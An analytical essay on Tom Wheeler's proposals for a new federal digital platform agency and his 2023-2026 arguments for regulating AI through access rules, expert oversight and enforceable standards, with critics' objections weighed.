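In 2018 Wheeler was still urging the companies to help shape federal rules. Axios' *Ex-FCC chief* (2018) describes a Harvard paper in which he argued that US states and foreign governments would otherwise impose conflicting ones. Cable operators had reasoned similarly in 1976, when they agreed to make copyright payments in order to grow.

Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, has called Wheeler the "progenitor" of the idea of a digital agency, which is generous because several people had the idea at about the same time. Feld (2019) argued early for regulating platforms as a sector in *The Case for the Digital Platform Act*, for which Wheeler wrote the foreword. A British government panel and a University of Chicago committee also recommended specialized digital regulators in 2019.

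In August 2020, Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman (2020) set out the proposal in detail in *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S.* Decades earlier, Phil Verveer, Wheeler's former FCC aide, had been the first lead counsel in the case that broke up AT&T. Gene Kimmelman was a consumer advocate who had worked in the Justice Department's antitrust division. The Knight Foundation, a charity built on a newspaper fortune, helped pay for the project.

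They proposed a Digital Platform Agency because they thought antitrust law too slow and too narrow. Antitrust law acts after harm has occurred, and they also wanted rules that applied beforehand. The government's case against American Express, over rules the company imposed on merchants, began in October 2010 and ended in the Supreme Court in June 2018. Courts also tend to judge harm by its effect on prices, which is hard to do when a service is free to users. Even if the government won, a judge might have to supervise the terms on which a platform deals with its rivals, a job that judges do not want and lack the expertise to do. Wheeler and his co-authors would keep antitrust enforcement but did not expect it to do much about privacy, data security or misinformation.

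They also rejected giving the work to an existing regulator. The FTC already handles mergers, advertising, funeral homes and robocalls, and Congress had cut back its powers and budget when the agency tried to act early. The FCC had no authority over platforms. They added that an old agency carries decades of habits and court precedents, even if Congress updates its statute, and noted that Congress had first put communications under the railroad regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, before creating the FCC in 1934.

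Their argument also depends on the speed of change. They wrote that the telephone took 125 years to connect a billion people, while Android phones took less than six. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Android phones used mobile networks that other companies had spent decades building. But it supports the narrower point that a service can become dominant before an ordinary lawsuit finishes.

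### Duties, codes and enforcement

Congress would give the agency two principles from common law, the law that judges have built up through their decisions. The duty of care requires a seller to anticipate the harm a product may do and reduce it. Courts applied it to railroads whose cinders set fire to barns, and in 1916 to Buick for a defective wooden wheel that another company had made. Under this duty, a platform would have to look for privacy and security risks when designing a product, protect personal data, and let users move their data elsewhere and have the original copy deleted.

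The duty to deal requires the owner of an essential service to offer it to everyone on fair terms. Wheeler and his co-authors traced it to medieval ferries and taverns, and to an 1860 law that made a telegraph company send messages in the order it received them. They acknowledged that historians disagree about its origins. The duty is close to common carriage, the principle behind the FCC's net neutrality rules. It would bind only "systemically important" platforms, such as those that control other businesses' access to customers. These platforms might have to connect with rival services, share some data, and stop favoring their own products.

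A Code Council, divided equally between industry and public representatives, would turn these principles into behavioral standards, which set expectations for how companies act and leave the design of the technology to them. The process would run as follows:

1. The agency votes to open a subject, on its own motion or at the request of the council, a company or a member of the public.
2. The council has six months to gather evidence and recommend a code, with minority reports if its members disagree.
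3. The agency takes public comments for up to three months.
4. The agency adopts, rejects or amends the code line by line and publishes its reasons.

If the council failed, or if the agency preferred not to use it, the agency could write a rule itself, a process that would normally take at least six months. Three commissioners would run the agency, no more than two of them from the same party. They could demand documents, impose fines and issue injunctions. People who were harmed could bring claims before the agency or in federal court.

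Nine months is quick by Washington standards, but the proposal set no deadline for the agency's final review and could not prevent companies from suing afterwards. It also called for the statute to be as general as possible, but now that *Loper Bright* has ended judges' deference to agencies, Congress would have to state explicitly how much discretion the new agency has.

### What came from the FCC

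Wheeler told the Brookings audience that running the FCC, "trying to use a statute written in 1934 when television didn't even exist," had convinced him that digital companies need a new agency. His explanation is believable, given his long fight over how to classify broadband under that law.

The proposal also describes how one of its authors, who can only be Wheeler, helped write a voluntary consumer code for mobile phone companies, meant to show that the industry did not need regulation. Every company had a veto while the code was being written. Later, as a regulator, he asked the industry to add a promise on unlocking phones. The large carriers honored the addition but resented that some others did not. He concluded that companies can write workable rules if government can enforce them, which is the reasoning behind the Code Council. He drew a similar lesson from cybersecurity, where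 as chairman he had relied on a federal framework that nobody could enforce.

The model for moving data between platforms was number portability, the rule that lets customers keep their phone numbers when they switch carriers. Wheeler had fought the rule at CTIA, but the paper calls it one of the most important pro-competitive rules in telecommunications.

According to the paper, companies object that detailed rules are too rigid and that general standards are too uncertain, which leaves no regulation as the only outcome they accept. Wheeler had heard the second complaint about the general conduct standard in his 2015 net neutrality order. Both complaints can be justified, however, and the FCC's slow handling of zero-rating did leave companies uncertain.

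Much of the proposed agency's design came from models outside the FCC. Wheeler and his co-authors cited fire codes, which industry bodies write and governments enforce, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They also cited Britain's order that its nine largest banks let customers share their account data with competitors. By mid-2020 nearly 200 outside companies had permission to use the data, and 70 were operating. The British order is probably their best evidence, because an earlier scheme there had failed when the banks would not cooperate.

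### The Bennet bill and the reviews

Bennet introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act on May 12, 2022. Wheeler and Verveer both endorsed the bill in his office's press release, *Bennet Introduces Landmark Legislation to Establish Federal Commission to Oversee Digital Platforms* (2022). According to the release, five commissioners would write rules, impose penalties, and review mergers by systemically important platforms. Bennet kept the idea of a code council, with 18 members (LexBlog, *Sen. Bennet Introduces Digital Platform Commission Act*, 2022). The commission's planned budget was $100 million in the first year, rising to $500 million by the fifth (Tech Policy Press, *Digital Platform Commission Act Introduced in U.S. Senate*).

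Bennet reintroduced the bill in May 2023 with Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat. According to Akin Gump's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023), the new version would also make certain platforms audit their algorithms and publish risk assessments. The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. Congress Docket's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023) lists no later action, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. In October 2023, an audience member at Brookings who had worked on the 1996 Telecommunications Act in the Clinton White House put the chances of such an agency being created at one in a thousand. He expected the industries and agencies that benefited from the existing arrangements to defend them.

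Reviewers of *Techlash* found Wheeler's diagnosis more convincing than his remedy or its chances of adoption. Kirkus Reviews called his plan "rock-solid" but doubted that politicians would have the courage to act on it. Publishers Weekly (2023) found him persuasive on why technology executives cannot regulate themselves, but called his recommendations "somewhat unspecific". That criticism also applies to the 2020 paper, which sets out a detailed procedure but leaves most of the obligations for the Code Council to decide. Wheeler and his co-authors did this deliberately because they expected technology to overtake anything more precise.

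### Objections and replies

Some critics thought the agency would have the wrong scope. The Atlantic Council's *Why a well-intended ‘Digital Platform Agency’ may not fit our global, networked* (2020) argued that a national regulator was better suited to the twentieth century and that the real problem was data, not platforms. The objection about data is weak, since much of the proposal concerns who may hold, move and use it.

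Overlap with the FTC is a more practical problem. Under the 2020 proposal, the FTC would keep its powers over antitrust and deceptive practices, while the new agency would fill gaps, give advice and monitor companies under court orders. The design also avoids another gap like the one that reclassifying broadband had opened in the FTC's authority. But a platform that favored its own products might still have to answer to two agencies for the same conduct. Bennet's bill would have required a formal agreement between the agencies, according to TechTarget, while a rival House bill would have put a new bureau inside the FTC.

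RealClearPolicy's *The Federal Digital Platform Commission Would Be a Big Mistake* (2022) warned that Bennet's commission, with fines of up to 15% of global revenue, would "severely hamper innovation" in an industry that the United States led under light regulation. Wheeler and his co-authors argued that dominant companies themselves hold innovation back by shutting out newcomers. Facebook had overtaken Myspace in the 2000s with a better product, they noted, but a newcomer could not do the same to Facebook because it would lack Facebook's data on users. TikTok's rapid growth at the time counts against that claim, though TikTok had a rich parent company. Telephones provide better evidence for Wheeler's side, because number portability made it easier to switch. Sharing data between platforms would be harder, as an economist quoted in their paper warned, because someone must decide which data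 to share, how often and at what price.

The most serious objection is capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. A few very rich companies would have a permanent reason to lobby the proposed agency, and industry would hold half the seats on the Code Council. Wheeler and colleagues replied that the council could only recommend, and that the agency could rewrite its codes or bypass it. They also wanted the agency to gather its own facts, because companies and the analysts they fund present evidence selectively. These safeguards work only if the agency uses them, and congressional auditors had found that the SEC's supervision of FINRA, an example Wheeler and colleagues cited, varied and needed strengthening. As another protection, Public Knowledge's *Digital Regulator Proposal Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) proposes leaving state and other federal regulators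 free to act if the new agency does not.

A president can also capture an agency. In the 2025 Shorenstein Center interview, Wheeler accused Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman under Trump, of refusing to consider a merger involving CBS's parent company until CBS settled Trump's lawsuit. He called such pressure "coercive intimidation" and explained that companies cannot appeal an informal threat, because the agency has made no final decision. Bennet's commission would also have had power over mergers. The 2020 paper relied on staggered terms and limits on party membership to keep the agency independent, but the FCC already has both.

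## Applying telecom regulation to AI, 2023 to 2026

Wheeler extended his proposal for a digital agency to AI in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In an opinion piece, Wheeler (2023) contrasted the "torrid pace" of AI with the "torpid processes" for protecting the public from its effects. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported licensing AI developers that year. Wheeler rejected licensing as impractical and also as anti-competitive, because a license protects the companies that already hold one.

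In September 2023, Wheeler was still fairly optimistic about Washington. In *Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation*, Wheeler (2023) praised bipartisan work in Congress and the voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated with AI companies and that the FTC was to enforce. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance, which limits what existing agencies can do about AI without a new law.

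In 2024 Wheeler and Blair Levin, who had been the FCC's chief of staff when it began carrying out the 1996 Telecommunications Act, called for supervised AI safety standards. *With AI we need both competition and safety*, published by Brookings, argued that the same enforceable standards must apply to everyone, because otherwise some companies would cut corners and leave society to bear the consequences, in a "race to the bottom". Wheeler and Levin considered voluntary codes commendable but inadequate. They also warned that open-source models make safety harder to achieve, because anyone with the necessary skills can alter them.

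### The last mile and the AI stack

By the end of 2025 Wheeler was writing less about safety standards and more about who controls what AI companies need. His December slides, *Harnessing AI for Global Good* (Wheeler, 2025), listed the leading chips and models, and Google, Meta and Amazon each had products in both lists. He asked whether the industry was spending so much on computing in pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, or in "Pursuit of Control". Other Brookings scholars on a panel with him that month also saw a risk that AI would repeat the internet's consolidation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025).

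In January 2026 Wheeler spoke at the European Parliament, at an event marking ten years of the EU's net neutrality rules. The published version, Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), names three chokepoints: data, computing power and models. Three companies control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing. He cited researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models, which customers can use only on the developer's terms, get about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, although open models are often cheaper and nearly as good. Wheeler blamed the cost of switching. Applications connect to a model through an application programming interface (API), which the model's owner can change at will. When OpenAI changed the API for GPT-3.5, he said, hundreds of applications faced costly changes.

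Wheeler made the full comparison between AI and telecommunications in *Governing the AI transition*, which Brookings published on February 9, 2026, a day after the Telecommunications Act of 1996 turned thirty. Before the Act, telephone, cable and broadcasting had separate technologies and separate rules. Once all three carried digital bits, the separation stopped making sense. Wheeler credits Congress with not trying to guess which technology would win. Instead, Congress let companies enter one another's markets and told the FCC to deal with the chokepoints that incumbents could use against rivals. The FCC took more than 100 rulemakings and other actions to do this.

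The main chokepoint was the "last mile", the physical connection between the network and the customer. A new telephone company could build switches and long-distance lines, but to reach a household it had to use the incumbent's wire or lay another one down the street.

AI services depend on four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Cloud companies buy chips and rent out computing capacity, developers use that capacity to train and run models, and applications use the models for particular tasks. A company often has to buy one layer from a supplier that competes with it in another. Wheeler describes these chokepoints as economic, whereas the last mile of a telecom network was a physical one, but he considers them just as capable of shutting out newcomers.

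He accepts that a company owning several layers may offer a cheaper, better or safer product, but he worries about where it will look for profit. Models are very expensive to train, while competition and open models push their prices down, so he expects developers to move into applications. AT&T made a similar move into local service after MCI and Sprint had made long-distance calls cheap. The local companies responded with bundles of telephone, television and broadband that customers found hard to leave. Google has already put its Gemini model into Gmail and Docs. An independent company selling an email assistant might therefore have to rent its model from the owner of a rival assistant.

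### Access first, safety second

Wheeler wants an independent expert agency to regulate AI in two steps. The first is to set *ex ante* rules, which apply before harm occurs. Owners of essential inputs, including computing capacity and models, would have to offer them on "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory terms". The rules would also require products from different companies to work together and limit companies' use of default settings and bundles to favor their own applications. They resemble his 2015 net neutrality order, but would apply to cloud companies and model developers instead of internet providers.

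The second step, which he calls *ex post* governance, deals with the effects of AI through safety evaluations, audits, civil rights and consumer protection, and antitrust cases.

Wheeler insists on this order, writing that the second step is "impossible without step one" because nobody can audit or hold accountable systems they "cannot see, test, or access". But a competitor needs to buy a service on fair terms, while an inspector needs test results, internal records and the system itself. A developer could sell to every customer on equal terms and still hide its safety tests. Congress could also give inspectors the access they need without requiring companies to deal with their rivals, as it already does for bank examiners.

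Other parts of Wheeler's writing count against the claim. In the same essay, he quotes former FTC chair Lina Khan saying that there is "no AI exception to the laws on the books". Laws against fraud, discrimination and collusion already apply, even though no one has opened the stack. He also makes the access duties subject to safety and national security protections, so someone must judge what is safe before deciding who gets access. In 2024, he and Levin had started with safety standards. In 2020, he argued against relying on antitrust law because it acts only after the harm, which is a stronger objection to late safety testing than to late enforcement of fair prices.

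A more modest version of the claim is reasonable. Outside researchers can test a model more easily if its owner cannot cut off their access, and regulators who can compare more companies would depend less on what any one of them discloses. These are reasons to pursue access and safety together.

### Whether the comparison holds

Wheeler acknowledges that "scale won" after the 1996 Act: broadcasting became more concentrated, much of the old AT&T recombined, and a couple of national companies absorbed the local cable operators. He concludes that competition requires "eternal vigilance", though a skeptic could equally conclude that he is recommending a remedy that failed.

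Broadcasting is poor evidence for the skeptic, because the Act itself loosened the limits on how many stations one company could own. Telephone service is a better test. The Bell companies sued over the rules that opened their networks, and in 2004 a federal appeals court threw out central parts of them. The access rules were therefore never settled for long enough to be properly tested. But AI companies would sue too, and they have more money than the Bells had.

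Regulators also allowed much of the consolidation. Wheeler does not mention that his FCC let Charter buy Time Warner Cable in 2016, which helped create one of the national cable companies he describes. Nor does he mention that he was running CTIA in 1996, when it sought an exemption from the common carrier duties Congress was writing for the Bells. Readers of an essay about how companies protect their power should know that he was once paid to help them do it, though his argument may still be right.

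The comparison is weakest on the number of suppliers. In 1996 most households could get local telephone service from only one company, but a start-up turned away by one large cloud company can try the other two or a smaller one. Wheeler called models "the final bottleneck" in January and wrote in February that they were showing signs of becoming a commodity. Both can be true if customers stay with expensive models because switching is hard. In that case, rules that make switching easier, like number portability for telephones, would help more than a general duty to deal.

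In 1996, Congress could also offer the Bells entry into the long-distance market in exchange for accepting access duties. AI companies have no similar reason to accept such duties, because no law keeps them out of applications. But they do want uniform rules, which Congress could offer in exchange. Wheeler counted more than 300 AI bills in Congress and about 1,200 in state legislatures, and he returned to this possible bargain in July.

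Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the 1990s. He is the best-known advocate of "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new technology without prior approval. In his December slides, Wheeler blamed "decades of succumbing" to it for the lack of American policy leadership. Thierer credits the success of American internet companies to that decade's light regulation, including section 230 of the 1996 Act, which protects websites from most liability for what their users post. Wheeler writes that the Act did not address the emerging internet, but this overlooks both section 230 and section 706, the broadband provision behind his first net neutrality plan.

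Thierer's explanation is incomplete, however, because early websites had few rules but reached their customers over strictly regulated telephone lines, whose owners had to carry everyone's traffic. This history supports Wheeler's idea of regulating the lower layers so that companies can experiment on top of them, but it is also a reason to keep the rules for applications light.

### Existential risk and corporate power

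On March 20, 2026, the White House released a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which left most of the work to Congress. Eleven days later, Wheeler and Bill Baer responded in *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), published by Brookings. Baer had headed the Justice Department's antitrust division when it and Wheeler's FCC opposed Comcast's purchase of Time Warner Cable. He and Wheeler complained that the administration had listed the effects of AI but ignored their cause, the power of a few companies.

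They proposed four principles. "Accountability" means that those who control essential AI capabilities must answer for the consequences, and "access" means that others can connect on fair terms. "Agency" concerns who decides what gets built, and "action" means enforceable rules under an expert federal agency. They added a chokepoint, the "middleware" that links applications to models. Accountability comes before access in this version, and they do not claim that either is impossible without the other. At the end of March, Brookings Press had yet to publish *Power & Peril*, their book on AI and the large technology companies.

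The March essay contains Wheeler's clearest statement on existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently escape its control. He and Baer wrote that much of the public debate concerned such "doomsday scenarios", but they considered it a "more immediate and tangible risk" that a handful of people, responsible mainly to themselves and their shareholders, were making the decisions. Wheeler does not dismiss the larger danger, however. In his January remarks in Europe, Wheeler (2026) warned that a few individuals beyond meaningful public oversight were making decisions with "potentially existential consequences". In September he discussed safety proposals with his Brookings colleagues Darrell West and Bill Galston on the Brookings podcast *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them* (2026).

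People who fear losing control of AI would also want an expert agency that can overrule a chief executive, but they might not want Wheeler's access rules to come first. Wider access puts powerful models in more hands, and more competitors can mean more pressure to cut corners, as he and Levin had warned. A few companies are also easier to inspect than many. Wheeler would presumably reply that a few companies can also resist inspection better, but he has not shown that breaking their hold on the market would make the most dangerous systems safer.

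### Standards and self-regulation

In June 2026 the leaders of the G7 met AI executives in Evian, France. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments not to "splinter". In *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (Brookings, 2026), Wheeler advised the governments to accept the offer. The companies would get uniform standards, but government and civil society would help write them, and compliance would be compulsory. The standards would cover the companies' behavior as well as their technology, including whether application developers could connect to models and obtain computing capacity. Auditors would check how the companies acted. The plan resembles an international version of the Code Council he proposed in 2020.

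Wheeler cited two precedents from finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Countries that ignore them risk being blacklisted, which makes banks wary of them. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes rules on how much capital banks must hold, which national regulators enforce. Central bankers from a group of countries larger than the G7 founded the committee in 1974, though Wheeler says the G7 created it after the 2008 financial crisis. Only its Basel III standards followed the crisis, so they drew on decades of cooperation that AI regulators do not have.

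Both precedents show that international standards can have real force. They do not support his plan for how to write those standards, because governments, central banks and supervisors run these bodies, and the banks have no seats. The bodies also depend on national authorities that are willing to enforce the agreed standards.

Google made its own proposal that month. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026) suggested that an independent organization, backed by industry and overseen by the federal government, could set safety standards for the most advanced models and verify voluntary audits. Existing laws, adapted where needed, would cover widely used applications. Wheeler also wants industry to help write standards under federal supervision, so he and Google disagree mainly about whether a company may decline to take part.

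Others defend self-regulation because they consider it politically feasible. *A high voltage vision to regulate AI*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that Republicans and industry lobbyists would block a federal version of the enforcement body that California once considered, while a self-regulatory model might win support. The failure of Senator Bennet's bills supports that forecast, though it doesn't show which system would work better. A writer in City Journal, a conservative magazine, also favors self-regulation. To show that people have long worried about powerful technologies, he or she quotes an 1881 complaint that capital and industry had "outgrown the forces of our government." The example supports Wheeler's position better, since Congress created a federal railroad regulator six years later.

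In September, Wheeler (2026) argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* for ensuring that AI labs consider the public interest when making decisions. On September 29, Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It provided for internal and external reviews. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that the accord left open the possibility of later regulation but focused on four voluntary steps. CBS News used the phrase "morally binding" in its headline, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026).

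In October, Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remained free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He had welcomed voluntary commitments in 2023, when he expected the FTC to enforce them.

### An AI bust

In *Too little, too late*, Baer and Wheeler (2026) returned to the argument that antitrust enforcement after the fact cannot keep pace with technology markets. In the case over Google's search monopoly, for example, the Justice Department sued in October 2020, and a judge ordered remedies in September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. Wheeler and Baer (2025) responded to the ruling in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era*, calling for a forward-looking competition policy.

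In November 2026, Wheeler warned in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like the railroad crashes of the nineteenth century could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The railroads had borrowed money to build too many lines, and after the crashes financiers combined bankrupt lines into larger systems. Today's largest technology companies have profits from search, advertising and retail to carry them through a crash, but many AI start-ups have no such profits.

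*Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, from Princeton University's technology policy center (CITP), also argues that the owners of AI infrastructure may keep most of the gains, whether the boom succeeds or ends in consolidation. But it presents this as a departure from earlier booms, which spread their benefits more widely, so it supports Wheeler's fear better than his historical argument. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, might survive a crash and give later companies something to build on. Wheeler's warning is also a weak argument for a new agency, because the government already reviews large mergers before they close. The government would need the will to block them in a crisis, when the alternative might be bankruptcy.

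### Who would control the agency

The hardest problem for Wheeler's proposal is keeping the agency independent. He still called for an "independent expert agency" in February 2026, although he says the FCC lost its independence in 2025. A February 2025 executive order required independent agencies to submit major rules for White House review and to follow the president's and attorney general's interpretation of the law. Trump also removed members of several agencies, and the Supreme Court let some of the removals stand while the lawsuits continued. In December 2025, FCC chairman Brendan Carr told senators that the agency was not formally independent because its statute does not protect commissioners from dismissal.

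In *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about an FTC commissioner, the Supreme Court considered whether Congress can protect commissioners from being fired without cause. Without that protection, the staggered terms and party limits in Wheeler's 2020 design would not stop a president from firing commissioners who disobeyed. An agency that decides who gets computing capacity, and on what terms, could then reward the president's friends and punish critics. Wheeler has accused Carr's FCC of using merger review this way.

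He does not explain in the February or March essay how a new agency would avoid the same fate. In March he and Baer wanted the rules to come from "democratic institutions answerable to the public", but a defender of presidential control could agree, since voters elect the president.

Congress could reduce the danger by writing the access duties into the statute in exact terms and letting excluded companies sue in court. Judges who no longer defer to agencies would also prefer a precise law. But exact duties go out of date, and Wheeler's main lesson from 1996 is that Congress should not define technological specifics. He would have to give up some of the flexibility he wants to protect the agency from a president who might abuse it.

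Regulators abroad offer another safeguard. Wheeler told McCarthy (2026) in a November interview, *Ex-US media regulator Tom Wheeler*, that "we have a lot to learn from the EU", whose Digital Markets Act already imposes duties in advance on the largest platforms. An American president cannot fire the Act's enforcers but can threaten Europe with trade penalties, and Wheeler noted in his slides the administration's promise to "stand up" to countries that "attack" with regulation.
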